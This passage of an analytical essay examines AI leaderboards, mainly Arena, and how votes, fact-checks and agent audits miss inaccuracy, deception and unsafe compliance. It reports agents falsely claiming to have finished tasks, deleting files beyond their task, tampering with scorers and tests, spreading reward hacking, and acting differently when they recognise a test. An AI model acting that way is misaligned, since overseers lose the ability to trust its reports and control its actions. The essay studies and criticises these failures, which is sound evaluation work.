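Arena has since begun to measure accuracy directly. On 14 July 2026, Arena (2026) launched a version of its text and search rankings that combines votes with fact-checking. Arena describes the procedure as follows:

1. It draws a random sample of battles.
2. It splits both answers into single claims and keeps those that are objective, unambiguous and possible to check on the web. A claim about a president's age qualifies, but a claim that the president is doing well does not.
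3. AI agents search the web for evidence on each claim and estimate the probability that it is true. Arena calibrates these estimates against claims whose truth it has already established, so that about 80% of the claims rated at 80% should turn out to be true.
4. It averages the probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average wins the factual comparison, and a larger gap counts as a more decisive win.
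5. It fits one set of scores to the votes and the factual comparisons together.

By the launch, Arena had checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles. It rated 87% of the claims in text answers as true, and 89% of those in search answers. Text answers contained about five checkable claims on average, and search answers about ten. If errors were independent, a text answer with five claims would have a 50% chance of containing at least one false claim (1 − 0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50), and a search answer with ten would have a 69% chance. The real figures are probably lower because errors tend to cluster in the same answers. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) also calls the checking "very pedantic", so some of the errors must be trivial. Still, voters meet false claims more often than the answers' fluency suggests. Accuracy varied slightly by subject and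 was lowest for legal and government questions, such as the tenant's.

Arena uses AI systems as checkers because, it says, models are becoming better than people at checking facts. They are also faster, since two million claims at one minute each would take a person more than 33,000 hours. But in September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do. The fact-checking agents should have less room for favouritism because they rate single claims and have to look for evidence, but they could still make the same factual errors as the models they check. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, an AI fact-checker did better when people handled the sentences it had low confidence in.

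Access to sources matters for AI judges as it does for people. Hou and colleagues showed four language models pairs of answers with altered references and did not let them look anything up. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made the models noticeably less likely to prefer an answer. Links to the wrong papers had a much smaller effect, of 2 to 4 percentage points. Without access to the sources, the models apparently judged citations by how they looked.

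Arena's method defines a factual claim as one that credible online sources show to be true, so it leaves out claims the web can't confirm, such as a model's statement that it has run a test. The method also gives every claim in an answer equal weight, although an overseer would care much more about some claims, such as a drug dose, than others. An answer with nine true statements and one wrong dose would average about 90% and lose to an answer that made one true but unimportant statement.

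### How the adjustment enters the score

Arena gives the factual comparisons a weight of 25% and the votes 75%. The fit looks for the scores that minimise

0.75 × (average misfit to the votes) + 0.25 × (average misfit to the factual comparisons)

The misfit is the usual Bradley–Terry measure of how improbable the scores make the results. With only two models, and leaving aside a small technical penalty, the solution is simple. If model A gets a share p of the votes and a share q of the factual comparisons, the adjusted scores give it an expected win rate of

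0.75p + 0.25q

A model that gets 54% of the votes against a rival keeps its lead unless its share of the factual comparisons falls below 38%. For a model with 65% of the votes, the threshold is 5%. The September leader's expected share against the 22nd-ranked model would have been about 54%.

Arena writes that a model with poor factuality will be essentially unable to top the leaderboard. That is plausible, but mainly because the leading models are close in votes. If one model became much more popular than the rest, it could come first despite poor factuality, even with factuality weighted at 25%.

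The weight is also a judgment about what matters. Arena argues that a ranking based only on facts would reward models for saying nothing. Under its rules, if only one of two answers makes checkable claims, the comparison is a tie when those claims are mostly true and a loss for that answer when they are mostly false. A model that avoided every factual claim would therefore never lose a factual comparison, and only the votes would count against it. A hospital might reasonably want a much higher weight than someone looking for recipes, but at launch the public ranking offered only 25%, and visitors had to switch the adjustment on.

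### Which models moved

Most of the models that voters liked best lost ground as Arena increased the weight on facts. Arena describes the changes mainly by company:

| Company | Effect of more weight on facts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT) | Up or flat |
| SpaceXAI (Grok) | Up or flat |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Down or flat |
| Google (Gemini) | Down or flat |
| Meta (Muse Spark 1.1) | Sharply down |
| Baidu (ERNIE 5.1) | Sharply down |

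Under the formula, a model that won half of the votes but only 40% of the factual comparisons would have an adjusted win rate of 47.5%, which corresponds to a loss of about 17 rating points. Near the top of the September text board, a loss of that size could move a model down many places.

At nearly every company, newer models had scored higher with voters, but Arena found that only OpenAI's had also become steadily more factual. Google's most factual models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, and the Grok 4.1 models were much less factual than the original Grok 4. Anyone using the ordinary Arena score to track accuracy at these two companies would have seen progress that the fact-checkers did not find.

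### Why votes needed a supplement

Arena's reason for the new ranking is that checking claims by hand is slow, so votes may not always reflect whether the claims are true. Across models, Arena found only a weak positive correlation between preference and factuality, and it calls the two "largely orthogonal", or nearly independent. This is strong evidence against the premise that votes track correctness, especially since Arena has an interest in defending its votes.

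Style and usefulness will decide most battles between models that are about equally accurate, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that voters ignore facts. The factuality score also favours cautious answers, which voters often dislike for good reasons.

The fact-checked battles could give a more direct answer. The earlier formula for a model's share of the votes used the probability that voters choose the right answer when only one of the two is right. Arena could estimate this probability by counting how often the more accurate answer won in battles where the two clearly differed in accuracy. It could then repeat the count for answers of similar length and tone. A result of 75% would mean voters are fairly good at recognising accuracy but seldom see pairs in which one answer is clearly more accurate. A result near 50% would mean their votes contain almost no information about accuracy.

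The new ranking uses votes to judge whether an answer is useful and AI agents to judge whether it is true. This is a better evaluation than votes alone, but people still contribute only their preferences. The agents do the verification, using rules and a weight that Arena chose, so an overseer who relies on the combined score has to trust the agents as well as the crowd.

### Guessing when a model does not know

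Another way to test whether votes reflect reliability is to compare them with a measurement from outside the platform. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions and gives models credit for admitting that they don't know. One of its results is how often a model guesses on the questions it can't answer correctly:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

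A model's guessing rate differs from its error rate. A model that can answer 90% of questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gets 5.9% of all questions wrong. A model that can answer only half correctly but guesses on 11% of the rest has a similar error rate, 5.5%. Users can more easily tell when a question is beyond the second model, because it declines to answer 89% of such questions, compared with 41% for the first.

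The most accurate model can still make many confident mistakes. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards for coding, visual puzzles*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test, at 57%, but came third on an index that penalises confident mistakes, with 20 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's 33 and Claude Opus 4.7's 26. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, GPT-5.5 answered 37% of the questions wrongly and declined to answer only 6%.

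The table below shows guessing rates from autumn 2026 alongside Arena's text ranking of 22 November (Arena, 2026). The rates for Claude and Gemini come from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026), and the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026). "High" and "max" are settings for how much effort a model puts into an answer.

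| Model | Arena text rank and score | Setting on Arena | Guessing rate | Setting in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1st, 1,527 | High | 11% | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5th, 1,507 | High | 50% | Max |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Below 15th | Max | 59% | Max |

The settings of the two versions match only for Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6.2 Astra. Arena added Claude Opus 5.5 to the text board at high effort, and the model's guessing rate at that setting may differ from the 50% at maximum effort. GPT-6.2 Astra had also been on the text board for only three days. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the platform's announcements, dates its arrival to 19 November.

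The three models rank in order of how rarely they guess, with the one that guesses least at the top. This is weak evidence that voters reward restraint, because three models would fall in this order by chance one time in six. Arena's fact-checks from July also seem to conflict with this pattern, since GPT models tended to gain from them and Gemini models tended to lose or stay level. However, those were earlier versions, and the two measures cover different situations. A model that knows a great deal can make few false claims in everyday conversations and still guess whenever a question goes beyond its knowledge.

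The figures show that a model can rank near the top of Arena's board even though, at its highest setting, it guesses on half of the questions it can't answer. Claude Opus 5.5 trails Gemini 4 Carbon by 20 points, so it would be expected to win 47% of decided battles between them. Voters see the two as nearly equal, but a test designed to detect guessing found a large difference. This isn't surprising if most visitors ask about things the models know. When a question goes beyond a model's knowledge, voters can't tell its guess from any other answer unless they look it up, and an honest "I don't know" may lose the vote.

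A proper comparison of Arena scores and guessing rates would need several dozen models, each tested at the setting that Arena ranks, and would have to control for how much each model knows. Stronger models may well collect more votes for other reasons, so a simple correlation could make voters look better or worse at detecting guesses than they are. Even if scores and guessing rates were clearly related, an overseer would still have reason to consult the test, because it measures guessing directly and votes could at best reflect it.

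## Detecting deception and unsafe conduct

An AI system deceives when it gives someone a false impression that its own information contradicts. A model that guesses a date may have no way of knowing that the date is wrong. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, is better able to know whether a report on its own work is true, because the record of the session shows what it did. Suppose an agent tells a user that all the tests pass when two of them fail. It made an error if it misread the results, but it deceived the user if it read them correctly or never ran the tests. The user can't tell which happened from the agent's statement alone.

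*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly distinguishes failures of reliability from cases in which a model conceals information or exploits a loophole to advance an objective. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, scores deception separately from overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task. Twenty-five of the cases involved both. An overseer would also want to catch an agent that deletes a folder without permission and says so, which is overreach without deception, and a model that openly helps with a fraud, which is neither.

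### When a false report wins the vote

Suppose a user asks two agents to fix a bug in a program that sends invoices. Neither fixes it, and the test they both run still fails. One agent writes that it couldn't fix the bug and explains what it tried. The other writes that it fixed the bug and that all tests pass. The honest report is far more useful, because the user knows not to send invoices yet. But a user who sees only the two reports will tend to vote for the false one.

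Voting for a false report of success over an admission of failure can be reasonable. If nine out of ten reports of success are true, preferring them to admissions of failure is usually the right choice. Voters then trust the false reports too, because most reports like them are true.

How much it benefits depends on how many voters find out in time. As an invented example, suppose that voters who believe the false report choose it 90% of the time, and voters who know it is false choose it 10% of the time. If d is the share of voters who find out before voting, the deceptive agent's share of the votes is

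0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.1 × d

If 30% of voters find out about the deception, the deceptive agent gets 66% of the votes, and it stays ahead until half of them find out. If the two agents are equally capable, fail on the same 20% of tasks and split the votes evenly on the rest, the 30% detection rate gives the deceptive agent about 53% of all votes. That share equals a 22-point lead on Arena's scale, which was most of the gap between first and 22nd place on the text board in September 2026.

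The argument assumes that a claim of success attracts voters and that they seldom discover before voting that it is false. In Arena's own data, however, answers that claimed to be able to generate images were slightly less likely to win. A user who asks for a picture and doesn't get one can see that something is wrong, so deception should win votes only when the user can't see the failure.

### How often voters find out

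Voters can sometimes check an agent's report by running its code. On Arena's web development board, a blank page shows that the agent failed, whatever it reported. Running a program is much less informative when the false claim concerns something that doesn't appear on the screen, such as a backup or a security check. Even with their own tests, the student programmers in Wen and colleagues' experiment accepted many wrong programs. The amount of code also makes checking difficult. In one week of 2026, agents on Arena wrote 40.3 million lines, or roughly 1,000 per coding session, and few users will have read all the code from their sessions.

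*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes work that seems to be going well until the user realises that the AI has achieved much less than it appeared to. It suggests that AI systems are improving faster at making their output look good than at making it good, especially on tasks that are hard to check. This is an impression from experience rather than a measurement. If it is right, many users discover that the output was worse than it looked only after they have voted.

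Some visitors test the models with a favourite puzzle whose answer they already know, so they will catch a wrong solution. Users can't catch a false report about what an agent did in the same way, because they couldn't have known beforehand which commands it would run. Puzzle prompts also weaken the claim that voters judge AI in real use.

Users catch some misconduct. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, which an AI classifier sorted by type and nobody verified. Of these, 622 mention destructive actions, but only 87 mention faking a measurement and 45 mention tampering with tests. Agents may delete things more often than they tamper with tests or, more worryingly, users may notice a missing file but miss a weakened test. The collection can't show which explanation is right because it includes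 only cases that people noticed.

Research on human liars gives little reason to expect voters to spot a false report without checking it. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments with more than 24,000 judges, who mostly had no special training or aids. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and believed 61% of true statements. In the invented example, the deceptive agent would still get 52% of the votes if voters detected its false reports 47% of the time. Voters might do worse, since participants in such experiments usually know that some of the statements are lies.

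People don't seem to be any better at spotting deception when it comes from an AI. In Carro and colleagues' debate study, people who questioned a single AI adviser, and could ask it anything, did no better than chance at picking the true statement. The comparison is imperfect because the adviser was defending a position it had been given, whereas an agent that hides a failure is misreporting its own actions.

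### Votes against refusals

Voters can also reward unsafe conduct without being deceived. A person who asks for a phishing email and gets one can see what the model has done and may still vote for it.

The main evidence comes from a study that Movva and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. Their method finds recurring differences between pairs of answers. A language model described each difference from five examples, and the researchers kept a description only if it also fitted a sample of other pairs.

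The 31-point penalty for refusing on Arena would mean that, between two otherwise equal models, the refusing answer won about 34.5% of the votes. Movva and colleagues read the battles in which refusal was most pronounced and found that models correctly refused toxic requests while their opponents often produced unsafe content, and that voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answers. Avoiding sexual descriptions also carried a 14-point penalty, even after the researchers removed every battle that contained an explicit refusal.

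Not all raters share this preference. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of training comparisons, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. Paid annotators judged those answers, whereas Arena's voters judge answers to their own requests.

The researchers then tested how training on the votes affects a model. They trained a small reward model on Arena data, and it scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer the unsafe answers. When they reversed the votes in the 1,000 battles where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its score rose to 46.2%, a gain of 37 percentage points (written as "37%" in the abstract). Its performance on other tests, including mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly. A developer who trains on Arena votes could therefore remove much of the harm with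 little effort, although the corrected model still failed more than half of the safety test.

Reversing votes of this kind also raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 112 points, putting it ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and moved 16 of the 30 models by at least 50 points. Part of the movement comes from the method, because reversing a vote turns a loss into a win, which changes scores more than discarding the vote would. But the size of the shifts suggests that some models ranked lower partly because they declined requests they should have declined.

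A defender of the voters can reply that many refusals are unwarranted. A model deserves to lose if it refuses to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program or to tell a nurse which dose of a drug is dangerous. The 31 points are an average over warranted and unwarranted refusals. Some of what the researchers call potentially unsafe is also disputable, since an adult who asks for erotic fiction may be harming nobody.

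The vote total doesn't measure safety, even though the reply is right about many individual votes. The person who judges a refusal is the same person who made the request. Someone who wants a convincing letter from a fake bank will dislike any refusal, however well founded, and the people who would receive the letter have no vote. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a better approach, an index that credits models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones. This requires someone to decide beforehand which requests are harmful. Votes could still help with the harmless requests, where a refusal that users dislike is probably a fault.

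### Agent Arena

In 2026, Arena introduced three rankings that look at what agents do instead of asking which answer people prefer. Agent Arena, which it launched in June, has no battles. A user gives one agent a job, such as debugging a program or preparing a spreadsheet, and the site picks the model at random. Because users don't choose, no model gets more than its share of the hard jobs except by chance. For each signal, Arena calculates

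effect of a model = average result with that model − average result with a model picked at random

If users approve 70% of one model's tasks and an average of 62% across all models, the model's effect is 8 percentage points. Arena averages the effects across all signals and gives recent sessions more weight. It launched with five signals and revised them in November. The last column below gives the likely effect of a false report of success that the user believes.

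| Signal at launch | What counts in the model's favour | Source | Effect of a believed false report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's final click on the task is approval | User | Improves it |
| Praise or complaint | The user praises the work more often than they complain | User's messages | Improves it |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's attempt to correct a mistake | User | Improves it |
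| Command recovery | The agent needs few attempts to recover from a failed command | Session record | None |
| Tool hallucination | The agent never calls a tool that doesn't exist | Session record | None |

Agent Arena improves on a single vote because users can approve or disapprove after every turn, and Arena counts the last click on each task. A user who discovers a false report during the session can therefore withdraw their approval. However, three of the five signals depend on what the user believes. An agent can't improve the other two by misleading the user, but they measure skill with tools and are weak evidence of honesty.

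Arena was aware of the problem. In the sessions it read, agents given a request with several parts usually covered all of them, and when they fell short, they typically left one part incomplete. Less often, an agent presented unfinished work as finished when it could have disclosed the gap. Arena called this "Bluffing" and considered it more consequential than an ordinary shortfall. Bluffing is another name for the false-success case. It wasn't among the launch signals, and a successful bluff would have counted in the agent's favour.

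### The Alignment Index

The Alignment Index, which Arena published on 8 October 2026, counts such behaviour against the agent. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions. According to IT之家, the index covers three kinds of misconduct: taking actions that the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have completed a task, which Arena calls deceptive completion. Arena found that newer generations of models did better, but that even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they hadn't.

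A judge decides these cases by comparing the agent's report with the record of what it did, rather than by relying on the user's approval. AI systems presumably do most of the judging, since a person who spent ten minutes on each session would need 15,000 hours. A judge with the full record can immediately catch the agent in the invoice example because the record includes the failed test. This method detects deception much better than votes do. The judge may find it harder to rule out an honest misreading, so a count of deceptive completions could include some honest mistakes, though the difference hardly matters to the user who sends the invoices.

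Even a perfect judge could find only what the record contains. If an agent gives a false reason for a choice, the session may contain nothing that contradicts it. A deletion that looks unauthorised may have been welcome because the user had agreed with a colleague, outside the session, that the folder should go. The record also usually stops when the user leaves, which may be weeks before a hidden fault does damage.

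Rare misconduct is another gap. Ninety thousand sessions divided among 27 models is about 3,300 each. If a model did something disastrous once in every 10,000 sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in 3,300 would be

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3,300 ≈ 28%

so the index would probably miss it. An agent that companies use for millions of sessions would do it hundreds of times.

### The agent safety ranking

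An ordinary sample of sessions would contain too few dangerous requests to study, so Arena picked 735 requests that a model should refuse from 180,000 real conversations. These requests involved cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. Arena gave each request five times to 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models worked as agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment without internet access, and other AI models judged whether they had helped with the request. *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported the results, which Arena published on 3 December.

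On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. The safest, Inkling 2 Small from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6%, and the least safe, M3.1 Flash from the Chinese company MiniMax, complied in 44.2%. Over five attempts, the average chance that a model complied at least once rose to 28.8%, and for M3.1 Flash it rose to 68.3%.

These figures also show that compliance depended partly on the request. If M3.1 Flash had a 44.2% chance of complying on every attempt, whatever the request, it would have complied at least once in five attempts with about 95% of the requests (1 − 0.558⁵). The actual figure was 68.3%, which means that it consistently refused some requests and repeatedly complied with others. Models also complied more often with requests for help with fraud (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%).

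Agents that started a run by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that started by writing a reply. The overall rate was 15%, so if every run began in one of these two ways, about half must have begun with a tool. Writing first may help a model recognise a dangerous request, or a model that recognises one may be more likely to write first.

In 29.5% of cases, an agent took some action before refusing. The figure could be a share of all runs or only of those that ended in a refusal, and the action may have been as harmless as listing the files in a folder. But a user who read only the final message would see only the refusal. A voter who approved of refusals would therefore be misled in the same way as one who approved of reported success.

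Arena describes the ranking as a preview. It hasn't yet tested closed commercial models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini this way, but it plans to. No person argued with the agents or rephrased a request, though doing so could have raised the compliance rate. The test contains only requests that a model should refuse, so a model that refused everything would come first. It needs a companion test with harmless requests, like the one in Artificial Analysis' index.

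### Why Grok 4.7 looks good on one test and bad on another

xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 82.7 on the Alignment Index, and Arena named it among the highest-scoring models. Two months later, the safety-testing company Gray Swan published results in which Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, the second-worst figure among 20 models. A reader might conclude that one of the two must be wrong, but both can be accurate.

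Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its researchers write their own scenarios and keep them private so that the scenarios don't leak into training data. They calculate the share of runs with cheating in each scenario, then average the shares across all 25. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one run, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

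The most important difference is probably how often the agent has an opportunity to cheat. Gray Swan's scenarios appear to contain one by design, while many ordinary sessions offer none. For example, an agent asked to summarize a report has no scorer to tamper with. If 4% of ordinary sessions contained a tempting shortcut and Grok took it 50.9% of the time, it would cheat in about 2% of sessions. A test of ordinary sessions would then correctly show that it usually behaves well.

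The tests also measure different things. The Alignment Index counts false attribution, which doesn't obviously belong in a test of cheating, and an agent could tamper with a scorer without doing much that the index covers. The score of 82.7 combines several kinds of behaviour, so the remaining 17.3 points are not a rate of misconduct that can be compared with 50.9%.

Misconduct may also be harder to detect in ordinary sessions than in Gray Swan's scenarios. Gray Swan's researchers know where the shortcuts are because they wrote the scenarios, while whoever judges an ordinary session doesn't know whether there is any misconduct to find. If Grok's cheating is hard to spot in a long record, its index score will be too high.

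Cheating rates also depend heavily on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. In large networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. These rates come from teams of agents and don't carry over to Grok working alone, but they show how much cheating can vary when only the surroundings change.

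Constructed tests also have weaknesses. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post from OpenAI, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) point out that test prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or it might treat the task as a game in which nobody gets hurt. Arena gave a similar reason for studying real sessions. The samples are also small, so Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate of 4.1% has a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. That uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 4.1% and 50.9%.

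The two tests partly agree. OpenAI's models led both, and Claude Opus 5.5 did well on both, finishing sixth on the Alignment Index. Grok 4.7 is the exception, and an overseer who had seen only the index would have had no reason to single it out. Both companies sell evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

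Which result deserves more weight depends on how the agent is used. A company that lets an agent work on code overnight, and accepts whatever passes an automatic test, creates much the same temptation as Gray Swan's scenarios. It should give more weight to the 50.9% and add checks that the agent can't see or change. For someone who gives an agent short tasks and follows each step, the Alignment Index is probably the better guide, though a few trial tasks with a shortcut planted in them would reveal more about Grok than either published number.

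## Whether the ranking withstands the companies it ranks

Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that AI companies can't train on them. Arena can't do this, because its visitors write the questions and the site sends them to the models it ranks. Any overseer needs some protection against the party it oversees. Volkswagen once sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly until the test was over, so the measurements, though accurate, didn't show what the cars emitted on the road.

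AI companies have good reason to want a high place on Arena. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by its scores. A model's score can rise in three ways without the model becoming more accurate: people can cast false votes for it, its maker can test many versions and publish only the best result, or its maker can build a model that voters honestly prefer. These need different remedies, but the public argument about Arena has often failed to distinguish them.

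### Private testing

Most of the evidence on selective reporting comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, in which Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, which took second place. The next largest counts were 10 for Google and 7 for Amazon, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Another 16 Meta variants appeared on the board for questions about images. The audit drew on about two million battles and 243 models. Because Arena's published records left out private tests, the researchers also collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 and identified the maker of each unreleased model from its answers.

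These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about who made them, and some of Arena's own experimental systems identified themselves as ChatGPT. The three months also included the run-up to Llama 4, so Meta was probably testing more than usual. But private testing was clearly common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact*, from around the platform's second anniversary, counts more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

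Whether every company had the same opportunity is still in dispute. The researchers found no private models from academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could test several variants at once. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that any developer could submit as many models as the platform had room for, and that large companies submit more because they build more. Its example is the Canadian company Cohere, which LMArena helped to test nine unreleased models in 2025, more than it did for OpenAI or xAI. The example is weak because Cohere employed several of the researchers and at least four of the nine models were part of the audit.

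LMArena also denied having an unstated policy, saying its rules on unreleased models had been public for over a year. LMSYS (2024) did publish them, on 1 March. But in the same reply, LMArena promised that a future version would state explicitly that companies may test multiple variants, and its *Chatbot Arena Policy* now does. Private testing was therefore never a secret, but a small developer who read the original rules could easily have missed that a rival might test dozens of versions. The researchers learned of it only when they wrote to Arena in November 2024 to ask why one of Cohere's models was appearing so rarely, according to a passage that Willison quotes.

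### Why the best of many scores is too high

Suppose a company submits two copies of the same model under different code names. Both have the same true score, but they receive different votes, so their measured scores differ by luck. If one gets 1052 and the other 1069, the sensible estimate is the average, 1060.5. If the company publishes only the 1069, it leaves out half of the evidence and gains 8.5 points.

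The gain grows with the number of copies and shrinks with the number of votes. For a model with n votes against equally strong opponents, the earlier formula for random error gives a typical error in the score of about

347/√n points

or 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 after 3,000. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of several identical copies will exceed the true score by the following amounts on average:

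| Identical copies tested | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

The leaderboard's margins of error cover only the chance variation in a single score, so they don't account for the role of luck in the highest of 27 scores.

### Two tests on the live site

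Singh, Nan and colleagues tried this on the real platform in March 2025. They submitted two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that can read images, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for the final release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

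LMArena, which gives the lower of the two identical models' scores as 1054, replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since with margins of about 21 points either way, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about one time in four. But a company that publishes the better of two results is exploiting this noise, so the overlap doesn't answer the criticism. A better objection is that a single pair can't show how large the gain usually is.

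The margins of error for the two different versions also overlap, by about five points. But chance would produce a 38-point gap only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version. The evidence is a little weaker than that figure suggests, because the researchers describe the two scores as the extremes of what they observed.

### Luck, or a more popular model

The figures for larger numbers of variants are not safe to quote as measurements of what happens on Arena. The Decoder reported that a company could gain around 100 points from ten entries. LMArena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width, which they had chosen themselves, determined the answer. A revised simulation uses Bradley–Terry scores. The revised text puts the gain at about 50 points for 20 variants, but its summary still gives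 100 points for ten. The conference abstract and slides mention neither figure.

For identical models, the two sides' estimates are similar. LMArena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives 14, and a formula in the researchers' appendix gives an upper limit of 18. But LMArena's rules let a rating count as stable after as few as 1,000 votes, and with that many votes per test, its estimate would rise to about 19 points.

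The serious disagreement is about variants that really differ. The researchers give an example in which the variants' true scores have a typical spread of 20 points. If a company tests 50 such variants with 3,000 votes each and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 47 points above the average variant's. The part due to luck is the share of the total variance that comes from random error:

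6.3² / (20² + 6.3²) ≈ 9%

So about 4 of the 47 points are luck and will fade as new votes arrive. The other 43 reflect a real preference for this variant that voters will continue to have.

The researchers count all 47 points as bias, since a rival that submits only one model cannot choose the best of several. *Feedback on Figure 7* counts only the part due to luck, because helping a company to find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". For market research, LMArena has the better case, because a company that tries 50 recipes and sells the most popular one has not deceived anybody about that recipe's popularity.

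For oversight, the 43 points matter more than the 4. If the variants differed in tone and length but were equally accurate, the company would have gained 43 points without making its model more accurate. If the most popular variant was also more accurate, part of the gain would be worth having. The score would be the same in both cases, and collecting more votes would not reveal which had occurred.

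### Unequal data and removed models

Testing models on Arena also gives companies data. A company that runs its model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends to it, and each extra variant brings in more. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three in an experiment, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimate that the top two companies, Google and OpenAI, received 19.2% and 20.4% of all data on the platform, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

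Part of the dispute over data came from different definitions of "open". LMArena objected to an earlier figure of 8.8% for open-source models and said the true share of open models was 40.9%. The lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama, which anyone can download but whose licences carry restrictions. In the researchers' slides, proprietary models have 61.4% of the data, which leaves 38.6% for open-source and open-weight models combined. That is close to LMArena's number, so the two sides roughly agree on the split but disagree about whether it is fair.

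Some models also appeared far more often than others. On their busiest days, one Google model and one OpenAI model each took part in 34% of the battles that the researchers collected, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. These figures exaggerate the usual difference, because each is a company's highest daily rate from samples of 100 to about 200 battles. The highest of many noisy numbers tends to be too high, as with scores. OpenAI's 34% also comes from the day after it released GPT-4.5, when Arena would have been collecting votes on the new model. LMArena replied that it favours the best models regardless of who made them. Reweighting can correct the scores for uneven sampling, but Reka still received fewer prompts.

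The audit also found that many models had been removed without notice. Arena listed 47 as retired, but 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025. Counting both announced and unannounced removals, about 88% of open-weight models had gone, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. That difference is modest. A bigger concern is that a removed model's score stays fixed while the questions keep changing. The researchers simulated four models, one of which was weak at the type of task that was most common at first and strong at the type that later replaced it. Removing this model halfway through 2,000 battles changed the final ranking. LMArena did not dispute the count of removals in its reply, and it agreed to mark retired models clearly.

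### Training on Arena's data

To test how useful the data are, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter model. Arena supplied none of the first copy's training examples, 30% of the second's and 70% of the third's. An AI judge, GPT-4o, then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

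| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, a relative increase of 112%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, did not improve. The training helped with the kind of question Arena's visitors ask, or at least with the kind of answer GPT-4o prefers, but didn't make the model more knowledgeable.

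LMArena rejected the 112% gain as a claim about its leaderboard because no people had voted on the answers. LMArena is right, and the researchers' conference abstract now states that the gain was on ArenaHard. The researchers point out that ArenaHard ranks models almost exactly as Arena does, with a correlation of 98.6%, but a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one that has trained on similar questions. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model answer Arena's questions, but it is a poor guide to how many points the model would gain with human voters.

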